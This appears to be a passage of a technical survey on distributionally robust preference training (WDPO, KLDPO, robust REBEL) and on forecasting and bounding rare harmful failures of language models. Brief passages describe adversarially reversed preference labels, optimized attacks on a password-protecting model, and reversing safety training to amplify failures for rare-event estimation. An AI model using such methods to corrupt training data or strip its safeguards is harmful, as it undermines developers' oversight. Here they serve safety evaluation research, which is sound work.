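### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimize the worst-case DPO loss over a ball around the preference data, defined by either Wasserstein distance (WDPO) or KL divergence (KLDPO). In principle, both allow prompts, replies and choices to change. But a KL ball can't include cases that are absent from the data, so if the data contain only one choice for each pair of replies, no radius covers users who would choose the other reply.

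Either problem is too hard to solve directly when training a language model, so developers use approximations. KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), and the developer sets the temperature τ instead of a radius. With τ fixed, the radius changes from step to step. At the start, the model equals its reference, every loss is log 2, and the weights are equal, so the radius is zero. Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.005 for one of their larger models. At that value, if one comparison's loss later becomes 0.05 higher than another's, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Nearly all the weight in a batch of 64 could then fall on one comparison, giving a KL divergence from equal weights of about log 64, or 4.2.

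WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

ρ × √(the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the data).

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as a comparison moves. Penalizing the gradient closely approximates the worst case over an order-2 Wasserstein ball if the ball's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. A radius that shrinks this way suits sampling error but not deployment shift.

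Text is discrete, so one cannot take a gradient with respect to it. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) ran WDPO alongside their own method and took the gradient with respect to the input embeddings instead. Their penalty therefore accounts for small changes in the embeddings, but not for a different choice between the same two replies. They also followed Xu and colleagues in dropping the square root, reasoning that √x is at most x when x is 1 or more. But when x is 0.01, √x is 0.1, so the replacement is only a tenth as large.

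The theory covers the original problems, not these approximations. Xu and colleagues assume a log-linear model, in which each reply's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also assume that every distribution in the ball contains enough varied comparisons to identify the weights. Under these assumptions, the distance between the learned weights and the best robust ones shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Sahu and Wells found a gap in the proof. The proof establishes error bounds for weights fixed in advance, then applies them to weights learned from the same data. Even with the gap closed, the theorem would not establish that future users' preference data will follow a distribution in the ball.

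### Simulated changes of taste

Xu and colleagues first tested the methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A classifier scored each reply for anger and fear, and simulated annotators chose between replies using a weighted mixture of the two scores. The weight on anger was 10% in training and varied in testing. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight on anger rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable.

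This shift is purely conditional, because only the scoring rule changes. It is also mild. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, even a complete change from the training mixture to anger gives a KL divergence of at most 0.38 for fixed prompts and replies. A KL ball of that radius around the distribution that produced the data would contain the shifted distribution. The practical algorithms have no such ball, for the reasons above, so it can't explain their success.

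In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They then evaluated it on five ArmoRM scores, including three that were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

The largest gains came on a public leaderboard of general ability. With τ = 0.01, KLDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 62% to 75% and its score for mathematics from 3% to 22%, but its score for multi-step reasoning fell from 44% to 36%. These tasks have correct answers and involve no change of annotators. The baseline also looks weak, because Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different data and it scored about the same as KLDPO, with 75.4% for instructions and 19.5% for mathematics. When they compared methods on a 1-billion-parameter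 model, WDPO scored lower than DPO for instructions (47.9% against 51.3%), whereas Xu and colleagues had found that it scored higher.

### Learning from the size of a preference

DPO records which reply won but not by how much. Sahu and Wells build on REBEL, a method that uses the difference between the two replies' scores. It works in rounds. The current model writes two replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training minimizes

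((1/η) × [log(π(a)/π_t(a)) − log(π(b)/π_t(b))] − [r(a) − r(b)])²,

where π_t is the model at the start of the round and η sets how strongly the scores change it. The robust version takes the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. Each case contains a prompt, two replies and a difference in scores, so the set can cover changes in what users ask and in how strongly they prefer one reply.

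However, the centre of the ball is the nominal distribution, which changes each round because the replies come from the current model. A user population inside one round's ball may therefore be outside the next round's.

Sahu and Wells could prove a faster rate because the loss is a squared error. For log-linear models with linear rewards and enough variety in every round, the error in the weights shrinks as n^(−1/2) for Wasserstein and KL, up to logarithmic factors, so robustness no longer requires a slower rate. They conjecture the same rate for chi-squared. In their introduction, they also say that the faster rate extends to WDPO and KLDPO, but in their conclusion they only conjecture this.

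In practice the Wasserstein and KL versions use the same approximations as WDPO and KLDPO, with the same gaps. The chi-squared version has a more basic problem. Its published objective is

the minimum over u of u + √(2r) × √(the average of (ℓ − u)₊²),

but the correct factor for their definition of chi-squared is √(1 + r), as in the dual given earlier. Suppose every loss is 1, so the worst-case risk must also be 1. At r = 0.02 the published expression is 0.2 + 0.8u for any u below 1, which falls without limit as u falls. For any radius below 0.5, the search for u simply returns the lowest value it tries. Above 0.5, the formula gives the worst case for a ball of radius 2r − 1 instead of r.

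The chi-squared version nevertheless did best in the experiments. On the anger and fear test, its reward stayed the most stable as the mixture changed. Sahu and Wells measured the average reward of the model's own new replies to 64 prompts. Their worst-case objective concerns prediction errors on scored pairs, so even an exact solution would not have put a limit on that average reward.

Their third test is the most informative about deployment because the shift did not come from an ambiguity set. They trained on one collection of prompts with ArmoRM scores, then tested on HH-RLHF, a separate collection in which people had compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. A method won on a pair if the chosen reply's log-probability minus the rejected reply's was higher in the trained model than in the reference model.

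| Method | Wins, 1-billion model | Wins, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The robust versions of REBEL have a modest advantage over plain REBEL. Results for the three ambiguity sets differ by little more than a point, and the reported uncertainties are between 1 and 1.6 points. A win doesn't mean that the model would generate the chosen reply, or even that it assigns that reply a higher probability than the other one.

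### Separate sets for groups, prompts and choices

Jian and Yang use a structured set with three separate limits, one for each part of the data that may change:

- Groups. Moving probability from any group to any other costs 1, because the groups have no natural distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is then total variation, and the radius is the share of probability that may change groups.
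- Prompts. Moving a prompt's embedding costs half the squared distance. Changing the replies has an infinite cost.
- Choices. Reversing a choice costs 1, so a radius of ρ lets a share ρ of the choices between any two replies flip.

The third limit leads to a simple formula. Reversing a choice changes the loss from log(1 + exp(−m)) to log(1 + exp(m)), and the difference is m. If a share ε of choices flip, the average loss therefore rises by εm. The worst case flips as many as it can when the model agrees with the annotator (m above 0) and none otherwise, so the robust loss is

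log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × (m)₊.

For ρ below ½, this loss is smallest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.1, that probability is 90%, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the probability rises.

Jian and Yang's theorem covers log-linear models and a version of the problem with a fixed penalty on moving prompts, with a rate of about n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. Actual training departs further from the original set by limiting how far each prompt can move, rather than only the average distance, and by taking a single step towards a more damaging embedding. Their experiments therefore test a training method, not a certificate.

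They built one test for each kind of change, again using anger and fear scores. At least two of these shifts lie outside every set they tried. In the group test, the six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data but equal shares of the test data. This is a total variation distance of 0.32, and the largest group radius was 0.2. In the choice test, the weight on anger rose from 20% to 80%. The higher-scoring reply always won, so when the new weight reverses the order of a pair, all of that pair's choices flip. The largest radius allowed only 20% of them to flip. The prompt test replaced at most one word with a synonym. Whether such a swap falls inside the set depends on how far apart the two words are in the embedding.

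The table gives accuracy in the worst group for a model with half a billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Training | No shift | Groups change | Prompts change | Choices change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Group limit only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Prompt limit only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Choice limit only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
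| All three | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

The prompt limit was the best single limit in every column, including the one with no shift, where it gained six points. If each set protected against its own kind of shift, the group limit would have helped most when the groups changed, and the choice limit when the choices changed. The results look more like ordinary regularization than protection against a particular shift. Evidence from larger models is mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method raised average accuracy by 5.3 points without a shift and by 5.2 points across the shifted tests. For a Qwen model of the same size, the gains were 1.1 and 4.0 points.

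Differences of a few points in the worst group may also be noise. Changing the groups' shares doesn't change the true accuracy within each group, yet the full method's measured worst-group accuracy fell from 85.1% to 81.7%. The smallest group makes up only 3% of the unshifted test, so its measured accuracy is based on few cases.

### From preferences to safety

These experiments support the claim that robust training can improve small and medium-sized models' scores under some simulated changes in preferences and on one separate set of human comparisons. None of them measured how often a model gives dangerous help or causes harm in use, so they don't give developers a failure rate to rely on.

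Even an exact worst-case DPO loss would be a weak measure of harm. Each pair that the model ranks wrongly has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a worst-case loss of 0.3 would limit wrongly ranked pairs to 0.3/0.69, or 43%. Those pairs contain recorded replies, but users receive new ones, so a model could rank every recorded pair correctly and still produce a harmful reply that no annotator saw.

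The choice of set also determines what the model learns from an unusual annotator. Suppose the model predicts that a refusal will win by a margin of 2, but the annotator chooses the harmful answer. The loss is 2.13, compared with 0.13 if the annotator had chosen the refusal. KL reweighting at τ = 1 makes the unexpected choice count 7.4 times as much as the expected one, whether it reflects a neglected group's view, a slip or an attempt to corrupt the data. Jian and Yang's choice limit does not change the loss on the unexpected choice, but reduces confidence in the expected one. In their tests with deliberately reversed training choices, that limit alone beat the other methods when an attacker reversed many of the clearest comparisons. A method designed for random errors did better when the reversals were random.

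Stable reward under changing preferences isn't always desirable either. In the anger and fear tests, a model is robust if it still pleases users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. That is useful if the new users prefer shorter answers, but a safe model should score badly with users who prefer instructions for making a weapon.

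## Whether closeness protects against rare severe failures

A model that gives weapon-making instructions in one of every million replies would pass almost any test, but over a billion replies it would give them about a thousand times. A developer needs to know how much more common such severe failures could become after launch. A small distance between the test and deployment distributions does little to limit that increase.

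Suppose the failure has a nominal probability of one in a million and the ambiguity set is a ball of radius 0.02. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that the worst distribution in a KL ball has the form already used for the filter, so the same equations apply, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01. For chi-squared, the worst probability is 0.000001 + √(0.02 × 0.000001), or about 0.00014. For KL, it approximately solves q × (log(q/0.000001) − 1) = 0.02, which gives 0.0029. For total variation, it is 0.020001.

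| Set | Worst case for a 1% failure | Worst case for a one-in-a-million failure | Increase in the rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 3 | 3.0% | 0.0003% | 3 times |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.02 | 2.4% | 0.014% | 140 times |
| KL, radius 0.02 | 3.6% | 0.29% | 2,900 times |
| Wasserstein, order 1, radius 0.02 | 5.5% | 0.96% | 9,600 times |
| Total variation, radius 0.02 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 20,000 times |

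The Wasserstein row is for a hypothetical filter that fails only at scores of 4.75 or more, which occur once in a million requests under the normal curve.

The sets differ little in how they treat common failures but greatly in how they treat rare ones. An f-divergence weights the penalty on each case's probability ratio by the case's nominal probability, so a huge ratio adds little to the divergence when that probability is tiny. Doubling the probability of the one-in-a-million failure adds only about 0.0000004 to the KL divergence that the radius limits.

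Making a failure rarer also barely lowers the limits these certificates provide. If retraining cuts the nominal probability from one in a million to one in ten million, the KL limit falls only from 0.29% to 0.22%, and the total variation limit hardly changes. A smaller radius would help, but it would have to be close to the probability of the failure. To hold the increase from one in a million to tenfold, the KL radius would have to be 0.000014, and a ball that small excludes even the harmless drift of 0.015 points.

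The large limits matter in practice. If people who had learned how to trigger the failure sent 0.29% of requests, deployment would look much like the KL worst case.

### What a density-ratio cap rules out

If no case can become more than three times as common, no event can either, however rare, because an event's probability is the sum of its cases' probabilities. The cap still allows large changes among common cases. For example, all the traffic could move to any third of the test cases, a shift with a KL divergence of 1.1 and a total variation distance of 0.67.

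A cap of any size on the probability ratio excludes kinds of case that never occur under P, such as the attack that always scores exactly 10, because any multiple of zero is zero. A cap is also a poor fit for people who search for rare weaknesses. If attackers raise a prompt from one in a billion test requests to one in 100,000 deployment requests, its ratio is 10,000. A cap is easier to defend when familiar users change how often they ask for familiar things.

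### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

A developer also needs a nominal probability to start from, and a test of 1,000 prompts may contain no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to estimate the risk. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the points to form a roughly straight line. They then extend this line to the size of the deployment.

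For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. This gives an elicitation probability of about 0.002 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. But the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, and the researchers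 left shifts between them to later work.

### A tiny distance and a large gap

Even without a shift, a test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred such prompts.

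They also prove that a small shift can make the gap as large as one likes. Take any distance above zero and any gap D, however large. For every sufficiently large number of tasks N, there are test and deployment distributions whose KL divergence and order-1 Wasserstein distance are both below the chosen distance, but whose one-in-N scores differ by at least D. (The one-in-N score is the score that one task in N exceeds.) The proof builds such a pair, here with a billion tasks and a gap of 10:

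1. In testing, the share of tasks that score above t is e^(−t). The one-in-N score is therefore log N, or 20.7.
2. In deployment, a share 2/N of tasks belongs to a new kind. Their scores follow the same curve moved up by log N + D, so they all score at least 30.7.
3. Two tasks in a billion now score above 30.7, so the one-in-a-billion score has risen by at least 10.
4. The density ratio is just below 1 for scores under 30.7 and about 2e^D, or 44,000, above it. So few tasks score that high that the KL divergence is at most (3/N) × log(1 + 2e^D), or 0.00000003.
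5. Moving a share 2/N of the tasks up by log N + D produces the new distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 2(log N + D)/N, or 0.00000006.

Both distances are below one ten-millionth. If any task that scores 25 or more causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion tasks rises from 1.4% to 87%. The average failure rate is still only about two in a billion, so a guarantee about that rate could hold even though a catastrophe is likely over that many tasks.

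As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the construction doesn't rule out a sufficiently conservative forecast or imply that every method fails at a fixed deployment size. The proof fixes the distance and the gap first and then chooses a large enough N. For the same exponential test scores, a KL radius of one ten-millionth allows a gap of at most 0.014 with a thousand tasks, 0.48 with a million and 101 with a billion. Someone who knew the test distribution exactly could make the forecast for a billion tasks safe by adding 101, though the result would probably be too high to use.

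A limit on the tail itself works better. If deployment makes exceeding any high score at most ten times as likely as in testing, the one-in-a-billion score in deployment is at most the one-in-ten-billion score in testing. The developer can then account for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many tasks as deployment will involve, though the fitted line may still be wrong. An order-infinity Wasserstein limit also helps, because deployment and testing scores of the same rarity can then differ by at most the radius.

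### Eleven models and toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method on 85,601 English prompts from WildChat that the dataset marks as toxic. They used six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The risk was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In each trial they drew 44 prompts at random, forecast the highest risk in a larger random deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual highest risk. They ran 200 trials for each deployment size.

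For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. The error neither rose nor fell steadily with model size.

This is good evidence that the method can miss natural risks even without a shift, since both sets came from the same collection. It doesn't show that forecasts are always too low. Forty-four prompts is a small test, and the reported factors come from each model's least favourable deployment size. In a separate analysis of a similar score, with ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An offensive first word is also much less severe than a catastrophe.

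The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its tail follows the forecaster's line. In one experiment, a model had to protect a password, and optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most 44-prompt tests contained none. This training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training that only lowered the risk cut it less than sixfold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error about threefold. But the training needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt, so these results don't cover an attack that nobody anticipated.

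### Weighting failures by severity

One reply is that a failure rate is the wrong quantity to bound, because it counts a catastrophe and a minor slip equally. *R-BED* (2026), following earlier work by Srivastava and Sah, splits the expected loss from failures into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm.

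Suppose an ordinary failure has a loss of 1 and a probability of 1%, while a catastrophe has a loss of 10,000 and a probability of one in a million. Each contributes 0.01 to the average loss. Within a KL ball of radius 0.02, the ordinary failure can contribute at most 0.036, but the catastrophe can contribute 29. With a cap of 3 on the likelihood ratio, each can contribute at most 0.03. Weighting failures by severity therefore makes the certificate reflect the catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce how much a shift can inflate the catastrophe's probability.

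The weights are also hard to justify. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, but this ratio was chosen to keep the ranking of models stable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case had neither a formal definition of severe harm nor a threshold for it. A developer can avoid a single scale by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports errors separately by level, and the models it tested made from about 3,000 to 63,000 errors per million queries at the level it calls catastrophic.

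If severity has no maximum, the worst case over a KL ball can be infinite, as it is for any loss whose tail falls off too slowly. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that the worst case over an order-1 Wasserstein ball is finite but very large. At radius 0.02, it raises the average of the worst one-in-a-million losses by 0.02/0.000001, or 20,000.

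### A set built for the tail

Deo responds by changing both the centre and the penalty. Deo uses extreme value theory to extrapolate the nominal tail from moderately extreme losses, which the data do contain. The penalty f(t) grows faster than any power of t, which keeps much heavier tails out of the set. One such penalty is f(t) = exp(t − 1) − t. At radius 0.02, it allows a failure probability of 1% to rise to 2.5%, about the same as with chi-squared, but a probability of one in a million can rise only to 11 in a million.

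Deo proves that, under standard conditions on the tail, the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the true risk as losses become rarer. In tests on Danish fire losses and share returns, the limits on risk were much lower than those from standard sets and did not understate the risk. But the proof assumes that moderately extreme cases can be used to predict how the most extreme ones behave. Schwarzer and Niekum's new kind of task breaks that assumption, because moderate scores give no evidence that it exists. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the user specify which kind of tail change to guard against, which helps only if the user can foresee that change.

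### Producing rare failures on purpose

Another answer is to measure rare failures better. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Importance sampling needs far fewer tests. The tester samples from a changed model that fails often, then weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one.

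Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create a model that fails often by reversing safety training. If that training halved the probability of a word, one step in the opposite direction doubles it, before rescaling. They sample failing answers from this model and use the probabilities of those answers to extrapolate back to the original model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates down to one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly.

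The changed model may produce one form of a failure and miss another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then become extremely unstable or collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues instead sample only from the original model and give more of the budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

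These methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, but not which prompts people will send, so even a precise estimate needs an ambiguity set to link it to deployment.

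## Setting the radius and checking the set against deployment

When an ambiguity set is defined by a distance, its radius determines how much change the guarantee covers. But most published formulas for the radius account only for sampling error.

For an order-1 Wasserstein ball around raw data, Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard radius for large samples:

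r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2)).

Here n is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions, and β is the accepted chance that the ball does not contain the source distribution. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how heavy the source's tails are. Nothing in the formula describes deployment, so two companies with the same test data get the same radius even if one is about to launch in a new country and the other will keep its current customers.

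### A smaller radius for a narrower claim

In high dimensions this radius shrinks very slowly. In *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) explain how to avoid this problem with a weaker requirement. The ball only has to contain some distribution that has the same best model as the source distribution, and need not contain the source distribution itself.

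The method uses a profile function, which gives, for each candidate model, the shortest distance from the sample to a distribution under which that model would be best. The analyst sets the radius so that, in 95% of samples, it is at least as large as the profile of the truly best model.

Suppose the task is to estimate the average difficulty of requests by minimizing squared error. The best estimate under any distribution is then its mean. Under the order-2 Wasserstein distance, the smallest shift that changes a sample's mean by a given amount moves every score by that amount, so the profile is the gap between the sample mean and the true mean. For standard normal scores, that gap is below 1.96/√n in 95% of samples, so the radius is about 0.2 for 100 scores and 0.002 for a million. With ten independent scores of this kind per request, the radius would be 4.3/√n, and halving it would still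 take only four times as much data.

The resulting confidence statement is about which model is best for the population that produced the sample. It does not give an upper bound on that model's failure rate, and it does not cover later changes in the population. For example, if every score rises by 0.015 after launch, the ball around a million old scores contains no distribution with the new mean.

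### Why validation on old data does not help

Cross-validation is a common alternative. The analyst trains on one part of the old data with several radii and keeps the radius that performs best on the rest. But both parts come from P, so this only measures how well each radius performs when the distribution doesn't change. It would give the same radius for both companies above. It also tends to select small radii, because protection against a shift usually reduces accuracy when there is no shift.

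Validation sometimes cannot distinguish between radii. In one of Guo's experiments, a shop pays 1 for each unsold unit and 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Over an order-1 Wasserstein ball with no limits on demand, the worst-case cost of any order is its average cost under the nominal distribution plus 4r, where r is the radius. The added amount is the same for every order, so the radius never changes which order is best. Guo compared seven radii on validation data in 100 settings, and all seven tied every time, so the validation results alone gave no reason to prefer a radius of 10 to a radius of 0.1. The certificates still differed, because a larger radius raises the guaranteed cost.

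### Radii from shifts that have already happened

Past shifts are better evidence. A company can measure how far each quarter's requests were from those of the quarter before, and a hospital group can measure how far each site was from the others. Split conformal calibration, the method behind the prediction intervals described earlier, turns such a record into a radius:

1. List the T past distances from smallest to largest.
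2. For confidence 1 − β, calculate (T + 1)(1 − β) and round up.
3. Use the distance at that place in the list as the radius.

With 19 past distances and 95% confidence, the rule selects the 19th smallest distance, which is the largest on record. If the next shift is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 distances is equally likely, the chance that the new distance is the largest is 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 past shifts, the rule gives no finite radius at 95% confidence. A company that compares whole years would need 19 year-to-year changes.

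Guo's version first predicts a radius from features of each task, such as its sample size or volatility, and then applies the rule to the prediction errors. In the stock-ordering experiment, the calibrated balls contained the true distribution in 95.5% of 25,000 test tasks, but coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. The guarantee is an average over the whole mix of tasks, so a user with a difficult task has less protection than the overall rate implies.

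An analyst without a record of past shifts can simulate one. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) divide the possible cases into regions and give each region its own budget for movement. They choose the budgets so that the set contains a required share of the distributions in a class they specify. How well a radius chosen this way covers deployment shifts therefore depends on how well that class represents them.

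All these methods are weakest in assuming that future shifts will resemble past ones. A launch in a new country or the week after someone publishes a new attack is not just another draw from the past quarterly changes at home. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so they study what can be done with partial knowledge of the shift.

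### Fixing a target instead of a radius

Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed robust satisficing in 2023 for people who find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a radius. The user picks a target τ, somewhat above the loss achievable under the nominal distribution. Training then looks for the model with the smallest k for which

R(Q) ≤ τ + k × W(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

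The number k is the model's fragility, the rate at which its guarantee weakens as deployment moves away from P. For an existing system such as the filter, the Wasserstein dual gives k directly as the value of λ at which E_P[ℓ_λ] equals the target. The filter's fragility is about 2 for a target of 2% and 0.85 for a target of 5%.

| Distance of deployment from P | Limit with a 2% target | Limit with a 5% target | Limit from a ball of exactly that radius |
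|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 22% | 21% |

The guarantee applies at any distance, but an owner who wants a number for deployment still has to specify how far away deployment will be. If the owner knew that distance, a ball of the same radius would give a tighter limit.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods by how much worse a trained model does under Q than the best possible model. Their bound for DRO, described earlier, multiplies the constant L by the distance from Q to the nearest member of the ball. Their bound for robust satisficing multiplies a smaller number, k, by the full distance from P to Q and adds a penalty that grows with the target τ.

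Which is better depends on what the user knows. If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO is the better choice, because the radius can be set to that size. If the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the tighter bound. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network of sites that order stock in advance and later ship goods between sites or place emergency orders. The planner knew that demand was rising, but not by how much. When advance orders were cheap, robust satisficing cost less than DRO if the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed as advance orders became more expensive, and DRO eventually did better when the planner had overestimated the rise.

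A filter's owner who expects harder requests but can't say how much harder is like the planner who knows only the direction of the shift. The two cases aren't directly comparable, however, because the filter's loss has no finite L.

### Letting a model choose the centre and radius

The ball might need a smaller radius if its centre, the nominal distribution, could adapt to each new situation. A shop, for example, could use a forecast of tomorrow's demand given the weather instead of the record of all past days. Guo tested this idea on 4,000 simulated tasks. One method used a neural network to predict a separate centre for each situation, while a simpler one centred the ball on the raw data regardless of the situation. Both methods set the radius using past tasks, with a target of containing the true distribution 95% of the time. A third method added a safety margin to the network's radius.

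| Type of task | Raw data | Predicted centre | Predicted centre with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations like those in training | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Situations below the training range | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Situations above the training range | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately wrong predictive model | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| All tasks | 88.8% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

On familiar tasks, both methods came close to the target. The overall figures are low mainly because three-quarters of the tasks broke the assumption behind the calibration, so they don't estimate how often such methods fail in ordinary use. The more sophisticated method's results fell further when the assumption failed, because it relied on a learned relationship between the situation and the distribution that no longer held. Its decisions were also slightly worse on average.

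The percentages are approximate because exact distances were too hard to compute, so Guo used a numerical substitute based on 64 points. In a related experiment on share portfolios, that kind of substitute differed from exact calculations by 25% on average in the ten cases where the two could be compared.

A radius can also adapt after a shift. Guo tested this on a simulated series of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change. A set whose radius was calibrated once, before the change, contained the truth at 59.3% of steps, and its coverage never recovered. When the radius expanded after the change and contracted as the system settled, the set contained the truth at 94.9% of steps, but coverage took 123 steps to recover. The average over the whole series therefore offers little assurance to people affected during the recovery period.

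New outcomes can improve the centre as well as the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* checks a model's predicted percentiles against outcomes held out of training. If 20% of these outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, the method moves the 20th percentile to that value. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ball, which changes both the centre and the ground cost. This can remove a lasting error that would otherwise force the analyst to keep a large radius. But the proof assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from the population the decision applies to, so if that population changes, the analyst needs outcomes from after the change.

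### A procedure for checking

None of these methods makes a radius trustworthy without a test. An owner can run one in four steps.

1. Declare the set. Before seeing any deployment data, write down the nominal distribution, the distance, the ground cost, the radius and the resulting limit on the failure rate. State what will happen if a check fails.
2. Hold back some periods or sites. Build the set from the remaining data, and estimate how far each held-back period or site lies from the centre, with a confidence interval.
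3. Label a random sample of cases from each held-back period or site, and test whether the failure rate was within the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on live traffic after launch.

The check needs both a site's failure rate and an estimate of whether the site lies inside the set, because a site outside the set can stay within the limit by luck. If a site is clearly inside the set and its failure rate is clearly above the limit, the calculation, the labels or the distance estimate must be wrong, because a valid bound holds throughout the set. The owner should declare the radius before the deployment data are in, because afterwards anyone can find a radius that would have covered the shift.

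### Why distances are hard to measure

Step 2 is the hardest, even with a single variable. Suppose an owner compares 10,000 difficulty scores from each of two quarters in which nothing changed. By chance alone, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the samples averages about 0.018, which is almost the whole radius of 0.02. With a million scores from each quarter, the average falls to 0.0018.

Extra data help much less when there are more variables. If cases are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, small balls around 10,000 sample points fill very little of the cube, so most of it is far from every point. Their volume implies that the distance between the sample and its own source is at least 0.33. A million points lower this minimum only to 0.21. Two samples from the same source are, on average, at least as far apart as this minimum, although the true distance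 is zero. Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The owner can measure this background noise by pooling the two quarters, splitting the pool at random many times and calculating the distance for each split. If the distance between the actual quarters is well above these values, that is evidence of a shift. A guarantee, however, needs an upper limit on the distance, which is hard to establish because of rare cases. If one deployment request in a million is of a kind that P never produces, a sample of 10,000 will probably miss it, yet the KL divergence is infinite. Without further assumptions, the owner can use samples to show that deployment is outside a KL ball, but never that it is inside. The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem unless scores have a known range, because a tiny share of requests can add any amount to the distance if their scores shift far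 enough.

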